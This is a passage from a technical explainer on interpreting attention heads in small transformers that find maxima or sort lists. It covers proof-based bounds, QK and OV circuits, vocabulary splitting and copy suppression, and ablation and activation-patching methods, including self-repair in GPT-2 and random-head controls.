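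| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Largest differences within rows, combined matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The overestimates arise because a worst-case bound has to allow for the errors lining up. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. For the four noise matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product could stretch a vector about 30-fold if the directions they stretch most lined up from each matrix to the next. These directions hardly match, and the product stretches vectors less than 8-fold, but the noise has no known structure that could be used to prove this.

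The quadratic proof uses the method with a limit of 97, or 14 units of token value, so it cannot rule out noise reversing the order of two numbers up to 14 apart. Only 37% of lists have a runner-up more than 14 below the maximum, which is consistent with the proof's low guarantee. Each additional matrix or layer would multiply the worst-case noise again, even if the actual noise stayed small.

### Later work on proofs and estimates

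Proofs have also exposed incomplete explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. It found structure that earlier explanations of such networks had missed, and proposed a new explanation. Proofs based on the new explanation gave strong guarantees for many of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore help an investigator find models that only appear to use the claimed mechanism.

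Extending the method to larger models is hard. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed MLPs, which earlier explanations of modular addition had treated as black boxes. People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features shared across layers. It obtained useful bounds for individual MLP layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. The errors came partly from features acting together on the same neuron, which an explanation that treats features separately leaves out.

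A more modest goal is to prove a result only for inputs near a given one. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate whether the most-attended tokens stay the same under every perturbation within set limits. For a largest-number head, such a result would cover only inputs near a chosen list, whereas the proofs by Gross and colleagues cover all lists.

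Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* sets small models as test cases for estimates that use the weights instead of sampled inputs. One family of recurrent networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and have no attention heads. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate from the weights of a 432-parameter network matched the accuracy of random sampling with the same compute. The attention models that find the maximum are larger, with 8,320 parameters, so the simplicity of their mechanism matters more than their size.

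### A maximum-finding puzzle with four heads

Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) invited people to work out how two other attention-only models find a maximum with 100% accuracy. The easier model has one layer and takes single digits. The harder one has two layers and takes numbers from 0 to 99 split into two digits, so it must combine the digits before comparing the numbers.

A partial solution for the easier model, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, measured attention from the answer position on 10,000 lists of five digits. The model has four heads, numbered from 0:

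| Head | Most-attended number is the maximum | Weight on the maximum | Weight on non-number tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 17% | 82% |
| 1 | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 0.2% |

Head 3 is a strong candidate for a largest-number head, but these figures measure only where it attends. The next step proposed in the solution is to measure its OV circuit with a table of how attending to each digit changes the logit of each possible answer, first without position and then for each of the five positions. A strong diagonal in this table would indicate that the head copies the digit it attends to.

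The model's four heads also make it harder to interpret than the models of Gross and colleagues. Head 2 puts 44% of its attention on the maximum, so it may also contribute to the answer. Its OV table needs the same examination before anyone can attribute the model's accuracy to head 3 alone.

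## Reading attention and output together in heads that find the next larger number

In the models that find a maximum, the OV circuit copies almost every number, so the attention pattern is almost enough to predict the answer. Attention is a less reliable guide in models that sort. It can peak on the wrong number while the model still outputs the right one, and a head can attend to the right number but lower its logit.

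### A one-layer model that sorts

In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) trained a one-layer attention-only transformer to sort fixed-length lists with no repeated numbers. Its head picks out numbers in the unsorted list that are greater than the current one and gives more weight to those closest to it. This pattern was clearest in single-head models, and models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

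In October 2023, Callum McDougall set a similar two-head model as a public puzzle. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) used the same design to study how the heads develop during training. After the unsorted list and a separator, the model outputs the sorted list one number at a time, using each new number as the next query token.

On the list 7, 12, 3, 9, the algorithm runs as follows:

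| Query token | Larger numbers in the list | Head attends most to | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | (no size to compare) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7, 9, 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 9, 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The numbers already written stay in the context, so by the last step the head can attend to two 3s, two 7s and two 9s. These repeats don't cause errors as long as the QK table gives low scores to every number no larger than the query.

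*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier account of the experiments by Urdshals and Urdshals, describes the two tables in a model with one head. The QK table has a band of high scores just above the diagonal, where the attended number is slightly larger than the query, and a band of low scores below it. The OV table has a clear positive diagonal, so the head copies the number it attends to. This model reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps.

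An idealised version of the QK table shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the score of a number $t$ above the query $x$ is $-\beta(t - x)$, and all other numbers have scores so low that they can be ignored. If $y$ and $z$ are both above $x$, and $y$ is the smaller, then $y$ gets $e^{\beta(z-y)}$ times as much attention as $z$. When the numbers above $x$ are evenly spaced with a gap of $g$, the next number gets at least

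$$1 - e^{-\beta g}$$

of the attention. With $\beta = 0.5$, this is 92% for a gap of 5 but only 39% for a gap of 1. At a gap of 1, the next number's score also leads by only 0.5, so a small irregularity in the learned table can put the wrong number first.

### When attention peaks on the wrong number

In the puzzle model, when three numbers $x < y < z$ are close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still predicts $y$. The OV circuit explains why. Attending to a number greatly raises its logit, but also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

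The figures in this example are invented. The list contains 20, 22 and 23, the query token is 20, and the head gives 40% of its attention to 22 and 60% to 23. The rows for 22 and 23 show entries from the head's OV table.

| Attended number | Weight | "21" | "22" | "23" | "24" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.4 | +6 | +10 | −4 | −2 |
| 23 | 0.6 | +2 | +6 | +10 | −4 |
| Weighted total | | 3.6 | **7.6** | 4.4 | −3.2 |

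"22" has the highest total, by 3.2 logits, although "23" gets more attention. If the OV circuit only copied, with +10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the totals would be 4 for "22" and 6 for "23", and the model would skip "22".

More generally, let $D$ be the boost to the attended number, $b$ the boost to the number one below it and $c$ the reduction for the number one above it. If $y$ and $z$ differ by one and share all the attention, $y$ wins when its weight $a$ satisfies

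$$a > \frac{D - b}{2D - b + c}.$$

With the figures in the table, this threshold is $4/18$, or about 22%, compared with 50% for a circuit that only copies. However, the boost $b$ must stay below $D$. If the list contained 23 but no 22, all the attention would go to the 23, and the model would answer correctly only because 10 is more than 6.

The correction works only when the candidates are close together. If they were 22 and 30, attending to 30 would do little to promote 22 as the output, so the head would have to attend more to 22. A larger gap makes that easier because the difference in attention score grows with the gap. The QK circuit can therefore separate distant candidates, while the OV circuit helps with close ones.

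A test that checks only the top-attended token would miss this. In a sorted list of ten numbers drawn at random from 0 to 50, about one in five neighbouring pairs differ by exactly one. If the head's attention peaked on the wrong number in all those cases, the head would pass the test only about 80% of the time, even if the model never made a mistake. An investigator who had set a 90% cut-off would reject a correct claim about what the head contributes.

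Reading the OV table alone would also be misleading. When the head attends to 23, "22" gets +6, which makes the head look as if it turns a number into its predecessor. In the full computation, this +6 corrects for imprecise attention.

A better test multiplies each attention weight by the attended number's effects in the OV table, adds the results and checks whether the next larger number has the highest total. This test can still refute the claim, because with the figures above, 23 would have the highest total if only 15% of the head's attention went to the 22. An investigator could look for lists that produce such weights and check whether the model fails on them. In a model with several heads, the calculation has to include all of them, as well as the direct path from the query token to the output.

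Other sorting models show the same mismatch. Gatmiry and colleagues found that two-layer models that rely on only one attention layer often still predict the correct number when another number gets the most attention. They suspect that the MLPs select among the attended numbers. The puzzle model has no MLP, so its OV circuit has to do more of the selection.

Urdshals and Urdshals also saw stripes parallel to the diagonal appear in the OV table of their one-head model late in training, long after the model had learned to sort. A stripe means that attending to any number has a similar effect on the number a fixed distance away. The correction described above would produce such stripes, but their presence alone doesn't establish that the one-head model uses them for that correction.

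### Why large jumps cause errors

The puzzle model is weak on lists with large jumps because random lists rarely contain them. If the list goes straight from 5 to 45, the model has to rely on a part of the QK table that has had little training.

Urdshals and Urdshals measured this in their baseline model, which has two heads and sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. They divided the parts of the QK tables that matter for sorting into nine regions. The five regions next to the diagonal cover nearly all steps in the training data, and their average loss is between 0.02 and 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 96–98% for the correct number. Three regions farther from the diagonal each cover less than 0.5% of steps, with average losses of 0.30, 0.58 and 0.62. At a loss of 0.62, the typical probability of the correct number is 54%. In one of these three regions, the scores rise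 on average with distance from the query, so the head tends to attend more to the more distant of two candidates. The ninth region never came up in the training data.

The length of the training lists affects which gaps are common. If a list has $K$ different numbers drawn from $N$ consecutive integers, the mean gap between neighbouring values is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. For numbers from 0 to 50, this is $52/11 \approx 4.7$ in a list of ten and $52/21 \approx 2.5$ in a list of 20.

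Gatmiry and colleagues varied the length of the training lists from 4 to 64 while keeping the vocabulary at 256 numbers. Among models that sort with only their first attention layer, those trained on lists of 32 were 89% accurate on runs of 32 consecutive integers, and those trained on lists of 64 made no errors on runs of 64. But longer training lists made large jumps rarer. Every model handled jumps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, and that size shrank as the training lists got longer.

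Training on longer lists therefore removes one weakness but introduces another. A claim that a head finds the next larger number should state both the smallest and the largest gap for which it holds. An investigator can estimate both limits from the training data before testing the model.

### Two heads that divide the numbers

A model with two heads can split the numbers between them, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary splitting. In the puzzle model, one head handles numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. Each head's OV diagonal is positive only for its own ranges, so it copies only those numbers.

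The two heads divide the work by the number to be written, not by the query. On the list 25, 30, 41, the head for 28 to 37 supplies the 30 when the query is 25, and the other head supplies the 41 when the query is 30. Neither head finds the next larger number across the whole vocabulary. An investigator who tested only numbers below 28 would conclude that one head does all the sorting.

In the baseline model of Urdshals and Urdshals, the two heads divide the token values between them only after the model has learned to sort. In the first hundred or so steps, the loss falls steeply and both heads' OV tables begin to form a diagonal. The heads copy overlapping ranges of values for a while, then the ranges separate and the loss falls further.

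To test whether the later solution is simpler, they used the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A fall in the coefficient means more nearby settings work about equally well, which they interpret as a simpler solution.

The coefficient fell when the heads divided the vocabulary. The same happened without weight decay, although the tables were noisier and the division was less clear, so weight decay is not the only reason for the change. But the coefficient also fell slightly in the one-head model, which had no second head to split the vocabulary with. A fall is consistent with vocabulary splitting but isn't enough to establish it, so the investigator still has to examine the tables. Estimates of the coefficient are more reliable for comparing stages of training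 than as absolute values.

Smaller gaps in the training data led to smaller ranges. Urdshals and Urdshals explain this by the slope of the scores within each range. In an invented example, a head's scores can vary by 20 within a range. If the range covers 50 numbers, the score falls by 0.4 per number, and the nearer of two candidates that differ by 2 gets $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ times as much attention as the other. If it covers only 10, the score falls by 2 per number, and the ratio is $e^4 \approx 55$.

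If this explanation is right, the product of the slope and the mean gap should stay about the same. On the line that Urdshals and Urdshals fitted to their measurements, it rises only from 0.48 to 0.54 as the mean gap grows from 2.3 to 18.3. (They normalise the slope by the overall size of the QK weights, so these figures are not attention scores.) The evidence is correlational, because they did not change the slopes directly to check whether the model then sorts different gaps best.

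### How the gaps determine the heads' roles

Vocabulary splitting is one of three main outcomes in the two-head models. The other two are copy suppression and one-head sorting. In copy suppression, one head copies all numbers and the other lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to. In one-head sorting, one head does the sorting and the other head's weights shrink until its QK and OV tables are orders of magnitude smaller.

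Urdshals and Urdshals changed the gaps in the training lists by removing lists with large average gaps, drawing the gaps from a fixed range, or changing the length of the lists. The table gives some of the results.

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, many wide-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, fewer wide-gap lists removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
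| Ten numbers, fewer still removed | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One-head sorting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary splitting |
| 23 random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One-head sorting |

At a similar mean gap, increasing the variance moves the model from one-head sorting to copy suppression and then to vocabulary splitting. The variance needed for each change depends on the mean gap. A variance of 3.9 led to vocabulary splitting when the mean gap was 2.7, but to one-head sorting when it was 4.8.

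Urdshals and Urdshals propose that regular gaps make the task easy enough for one head. A second head would then reduce the loss very little, and weight decay would shrink its weights. At intermediate variance, they suggest, the second head is too weak to take over part of the vocabulary but still useful for small adjustments to the other head's output. They expect that changing the strength of weight decay would move the boundaries between the outcomes, but they did not test this.

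Mean and variance don't fully determine the outcome. Lists of ten with a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 produced copy suppression, while lists of 23 with nearly the same mean and variance produced one-head sorting. The shape of the distribution or the length of the list must also matter, unless the difference is due to chance. Random initialisation could cause such a difference, since some datasets led to different outcomes with different starting weights, but Urdshals and Urdshals did not study this systematically.

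The roles of the heads also depend on training history. A model with vocabulary splitting switched to copy suppression when it was trained further on lists with a mean gap of 2.2. A model with copy suppression did not switch to vocabulary splitting when it was trained further on ordinary random lists. Heads in two models that finish training on the same data can therefore have different roles.

In models with three or four heads, still only two heads split the numbers between them, while the others come to copy or suppress across the whole vocabulary.

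### A head that attends to the answer and lowers its logit

The copy-suppressing head developed gradually. In the model trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2, both heads at first copied part of the vocabulary. The ranges that one head copied then shrank until they disappeared, and its OV diagonal turned negative for all numbers. The other head took over the copying. By the end of training, the two heads had similar QK tables, so a reader using only attention plots would give them the same label, and only the OV tables show that their effects differ.

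The term *copy suppression* comes from a similar mechanism in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in that model whose OV circuit lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

Urdshals and Urdshals ablated each head by replacing its output with that output's average over the dataset. Ablating the copy-suppressing head did not change the model's accuracy, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident, with probabilities spread more evenly (higher entropy). The copying head accounted for most of the model's performance.

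The second head can lower the attended number's logit and still make the model more confident in the right answer if it lowers rival answers by more, because confidence depends on the differences between logits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the copying head gives the correct number a logit of 8 and its closest rival a logit of 3. If the second head subtracts 0.5 from the correct number and 1.5 from the rival, the lead grows from 5 to 6. We can't tell from the ablation whether the trained head works this way, since the ablation replaces the head's whole output at once. To find out, an investigator would have to add up the head's effects on the correct number and on each rival for each list.

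"Sorting head" is a poor name for this component. It attends to the next larger number but lowers that number's logit instead of copying it, and it slightly increases the model's confidence in its answers. The model still sorts without it, so in the terms used for a complete claim, the head is a contributor but is not necessary for accuracy.

A model can need both of its heads even when each is large enough to sort by itself. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two such heads. In each model, they set to zero the output of the head whose removal did less damage, and every model still lost most of its accuracy. Vocabulary splitting would produce this result, because removing either head would leave some numbers without a head to copy them, but so would other ways of dividing the task between the heads.

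Among one-layer models trained to sort lists of 16 numbers, only those with two heads stayed accurate on longer lists. These models used a vocabulary of 256 numbers, about five times as large as the one Urdshals and Urdshals used, which may have made it less likely that one head would only adjust the other's output.

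## Ablating, patching and redirecting the head

Tables of weights are not enough in a deeper model, because earlier components change the head's input and later ones change the effect of its output. An investigator therefore has to intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this approach to 2019, when Michel and colleagues zeroed the outputs of BERT's 144 heads one at a time. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the important ones.

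### Removing the head's output

An ablation must replace the head's output with something. The table lists the three common replacements and the effect each should have on a largest-number head given the list 4, 9, 6, if the head copies and no other component can perform its function.

| Ablation | Replacement | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The answer no longer depends on which number is largest |
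| Mean | The head's average output over many lists | The same, with a lean towards numbers that are often the largest |
| Resample | The head's output on another list, such as 3, 5, 8 | The answer becomes 8 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Later layers may rely on the constant part even though it carries no information about the list, so a drop in accuracy under zero ablation alone is weak evidence that the head orders the values.

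Mean ablation isn't neutral either. Among lists of four random numbers from 0 to 63, the maximum is 63 in 6.1% and 32 in only 0.8%. The average output of a copying head therefore favours large numbers whatever the list contains. A model that always answered 63 would be right 6.1% of the time, so 6.1% is a better baseline for accuracy after mean ablation than the 1.6% expected from guessing at random.

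Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far a replacement goes. Suppose a unit has the activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. The midpoint is $m$ and the difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the information that separates the two prompts, and −1 gives the unit its activation on the opposite prompt. If the two activations are 6 and 4, replacing the 6 with 0 gives a dose of −5. An experimenter who zeroes the unit to remove the information instead pushes it far past a full reversal, to a level that neither prompt produces.

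The choice of replacement value matters most when an investigator keeps only the components in an explanation and ablates the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran such a test and found that the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled outputs. Zeros inflated the result because they also removed components that suppress the answer. The choice can matter much less when only a few heads are ablated. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and arithmetic performance fell by about 60% with zeros and 55% with averages.

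A drop in accuracy after ablating the head is evidence that the model needs the head, but not that the head orders anything. Ablating a head that only carried the numbers to the last position would cause the same drop.

### Patching from one list to another

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on a source prompt into a run on a destination prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends prompts that differ in one key fact, because patching finds only components that respond to that difference.

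Suppose a model receives the list 3, 7, 12 and a query number, and has to name the smallest number above the query. With the query 3 the answer is 7, and with the query 7 it is 12. The list is the same in both prompts, and only the order relation between the query and the list has changed. If a next-larger head produces the answer, copying its output from the query-7 run into the query-3 run should make the model answer 12. The logits below are invented:

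| Run with query 3 | Logit of 7 | Logit of 12 | Logit of 12 minus logit of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Patch moves the answer | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Patch only does damage | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The damaging patch moves the logit difference from −5 to 0, halfway to 5. An investigator who reported only the difference might conclude that half of the effect had transferred, although the logit of 12 fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the individual logits.

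The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Copying from a prompt where the model gives the desired answer into one where it doesn't tests whether the component is sufficient to restore that answer. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two simple circuits. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

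Both circuits can occur in sorting. The compiled sorter's counting head and placing head form a chain in which both are necessary. Restoring only the counting head's output supplies the right ranks for the wrong numbers, but restoring the placing head's output is enough because it already reflects the right ranks. Two duplicate largest-number heads are an example of the second circuit, and corrupting only one at a time would make each look unimportant.

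A patch normally affects every later component that reads the change. Path patching limits the change to one chosen target, so it can test how a head contributes. A head that finds the largest number and copies it to the output should act on the logits directly. The head that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplies a number that MLP neurons then compare with another. If that account is complete, patching only the path from the head to those MLPs should reproduce the head's effect, and patching only its direct path to the logits should have little effect.

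### Separating the choice from the copy

A head's output is the weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so an investigator can patch the attention weights $a_j$ and the value vectors $v_j$ separately. Patching the weights tests which position the head selects, and patching the value vectors tests what it passes on from that position.

With suitable lists, each outcome gives a different answer. For example, the source list could be 12, 4, 9 and the destination list 3, 14, 7, with a hypothetical head that scores each number at 0.5 times its token value and copies the number it attends to.

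| Copied from source to destination | What the head combines | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% weight on the second position, which holds 14 | 14 |
| Whole output | The source's output, mostly from 12 | 12 |
| Attention weights only | 81% weight on the first position, which holds 3 | 3 |
| Value vectors only | 97% weight on the second position, with the source's 4 | 4 |

Answers of 3 or 4 support the claim here, even though they would be wrong for either list. They also distinguish the claim from a rival explanation, that an earlier layer had already found the maximum and written it at every position. In that case, patching the value vectors would give 12, while patching the attention weights would leave the answer at 14.

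*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used a related ablation that replaced some heads' attention weights with equal weights on every available position. The head still copies information from those positions but no longer selects among them. Ablating a largest-number head this way should leave the model with evidence of which numbers are present, but not of which is largest. The ablation should change almost nothing for a head that already attends evenly, such as the one in a bucket sort.

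### Forcing attention onto a chosen number

The investigator can also set the attention weights by hand. If the investigator puts all of a copying head's attention on the 3 in the list 3, 7, 12, the model should answer 3. This result would support a claim about the OV circuit but not the QK circuit, since any copying head would produce it, including one that normally attends by position.

Blocking a number is a better test of ordering. Setting the score of the 12 to minus infinity removes it from the softmax, and the head with scores of 0.5 times the token value then gives 88% of its weight to the 7. Blocking the 7 as well leaves the 3. If the investigator keeps blocking whichever number gets the most weight, the attention of a largest-number head should move through the numbers in descending order, regardless of their positions. There is no reason to expect that order from a head that attends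 to the third position.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) blocks chosen tokens gradually by adding $\log \lambda$ to their scores, which multiplies $e^{\text{score}}$ by $\lambda$ before normalisation. If this is done to the 12 in the list 3, 7, 12, the 7 should get more attention than the 12 once $\lambda$ falls below $33.1/403.4 \approx 0.08$. A head with steeper scores would need a smaller $\lambda$, so the value at which the two cross also tests a claimed slope.

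Their own experiments used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In Gemma-2-2b-it, they set $\lambda = 0.1$ for the hint's tokens in every head. This removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. Without the test on correct hints, they could not have seen that the intervention reduced the influence of hints in general.

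### Self-repair and GPT-2's head L10H7

In a one-layer model, all heads run in parallel, so none can respond to the removal of another. In a deeper model, later components can partly offset the removal by changing their outputs. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important head look unimportant.

Researchers first observed it in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary met for lunch, Mary passed the salt to". The right continuation is "John", and three "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. The correct name's logit normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers changes this difference by only 0.28.

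Part of the explanation is that L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and L10H7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head responds to what earlier heads predict. In a hypothetical example, a name mover adds 3 to the correct name's logit and L10H7 subtracts 1. Without the name mover, L10H7 has less to suppress and subtracts only 0.3, so the logit falls by 2.3 instead of 3. In *Copy Suppression*, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair among attention heads after the three name movers were removed. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the name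 and copy it when the name movers are removed.

The study also tested its account of L10H7 with ablations that preserve only the claimed function. On the OV side, it kept only the part of the output that lowers the attended token's logit. On the QK side, it kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and averaged out the rest. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average change in the model's output probabilities under such an ablation, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the change when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The share of the head's effect that the account explains is

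$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} .$$

On ordinary web text, the head kept 81.1% of its effect under the OV restriction, 95.2% under the QK restriction and 76.9% under both. The same test can be applied to an ordering claim by keeping only attention to the predicted number and the rise in that number's logit, then measuring how much of the head's effect survives.

More recent papers disagree about what backup heads do before an ablation. Gong and colleagues treat them as dormant, and search for them by comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers. Ranking heads by how much this effect increased separated the eight known backup heads from the others with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

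Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the dose to the few neurons that carried much of the verdict and measured other units' contributions. The contributions followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda ,$$

for 68 of 81 units, and in 52 of these $\gamma$ was negative, so the unit's support for the verdict rose as the main signal fell. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same kind of line, all with a negative slope.

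The two accounts may be compatible. If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a head contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, so it appears dormant. It contributes 1 when the main signal is gone, although its response was present all along. The linear account still rests mostly on one task with one-token answers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response in Pythia-410M. With each of ten heads removed in turn, the backup response grew and copy suppression faded. But removing only those heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so indirect routes probably matter too.

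An investigator who ablates a claimed ordering head and sees little change in accuracy should repeat the ablation with later components frozen at their original outputs. If accuracy now drops sharply, the head does contribute, and later components were compensating for its removal in the first test.

### Choosing the altered input and the metric

The result of a patching experiment also depends on how the investigator alters the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two methods that were common at the time, adding random noise to the embeddings of key words and swapping those words for similar ones. On unaltered prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged. Noise left weights of 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names,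 so it disrupted the heads themselves as well as removing information. In a list of numbers, replacing a 9 with a 7 is safer than adding noise to the 9's embedding, because the noisy embedding may not resemble that of any number in the model's training data.

The choice of metric changed which heads the experiment found. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. L11H10 works against the correct name, so restoring its output should lower that name's score. But after the swap, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, which left almost no room for a decrease. L11H10 scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 threshold, so it was not detected. Logit differences have no such limit, and the same experiment detected the head when it used them. A search based on probabilities could also miss the kind of head that Urdshals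 and Urdshals found in their sorting models, which lowers the logit of the next number.

Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which names they altered. They missed most of the name movers when they altered the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with nearly every method when they altered the first two names instead. This is a reason to change the query in some pairs and the list in others when testing an ordering claim.

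Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since they take little compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics conflict. Accuracy can miss a head whose contribution is large but doesn't change the top answer. It is better suited to a final check of a complete explanation.

### A patch can open a dormant route

Instead of a head's whole output, an investigator may patch only one direction in it, such as a direction that seems to encode size. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) how this can mislead. Their example is a small network that outputs its input $x$ and has three hidden units:

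- $h_1$ equals $x$ but has no connection to the output;
- $h_2$ is always 0, and its connection to the output has a weight of 2;
- $h_3$ equals $x$ and has a weight of 1, so it does all the work.

The hidden units are (7, 0, 7) on the input 7 and (12, 0, 12) on the input 12. We then patch the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally from the second run into the first. The runs differ by 5 in $h_1$ and 0 in $h_2$, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2.5 to each. The units become (9.5, 2.5, 7), and the output is $2 \times 2.5 + 7 = 12$.

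The patch produces exactly the predicted answer through a unit the network never uses. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely would have left the output at 7. As one check, Makelov and colleagues recommend dropping the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching again. Here only $h_2$ remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at its site. A gap between the two patches is therefore a reason for further checks, but it doesn't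 prove an illusion.

You can't detect the problem from the size of the edit. In the small network, the patch moves the hidden units by about 3.5, half the distance between the two natural states. Patching a head's complete output avoids this particular risk, but you learn less about what in the output matters.

### Random heads as a control

Any intervention on several heads can change some answers, so an investigator needs to know how many the same intervention on other heads would change. Gupta and colleagues examined 76 questions that Gemma-2-2b had answered correctly until the prompt suggested a wrong option. They replaced the outputs of three heads that attend to the suggested option's letter with those heads' outputs on the prompt without the suggestion. This restored the correct answer on 17 questions, while doing the same with three random heads restored it on 10.

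The two sets are only roughly matched, because the random heads came from layers 13 to 18 and the chosen heads are in layers 13 and 14. There was also only one random set, and another might have restored more or fewer answers. Even so, the chosen heads' advantage is 7 questions rather than 17. If the two results came from independent samples, the difference of 9 percentage points would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the chosen heads are special.

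The random-head control also weakened the claim that the chosen heads act through three later heads. With those later heads frozen, the chosen heads restored only 1 answer, but the random heads' count also fell, from 10 to 3. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the route is not specific to the chosen heads. Elsewhere in the paper, larger sets of selected heads did far better than random ones. In three larger models, eight selected heads restored 69–92% of the answers, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%.

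Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a stricter control, ablating as many random heads in each layer as the chosen set has there. Xu also ablates all heads in those layers to find the largest possible effect. In a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word, ablating four chosen heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while ablating four other heads from that layer had no effect.

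Random control sets can include important components by accident. Gupta and colleagues compared two successive training stages of Tulu-3-8B and gave each version the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, the swap moved each version at least 61% of the way to the other's behaviour. Swapping some random sets of layers moved the behaviour 63–74% of the way. These sets all included layer 17, which contains the main later head through which the hints act. The researchers then drew 20 new sets that avoided the relevant layers, and none moved the behaviour by as much as 30%. They specified these new controls in advance, but only after seeing the problem with layer 17 in the first controls.

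### Testing a whole hypothesis

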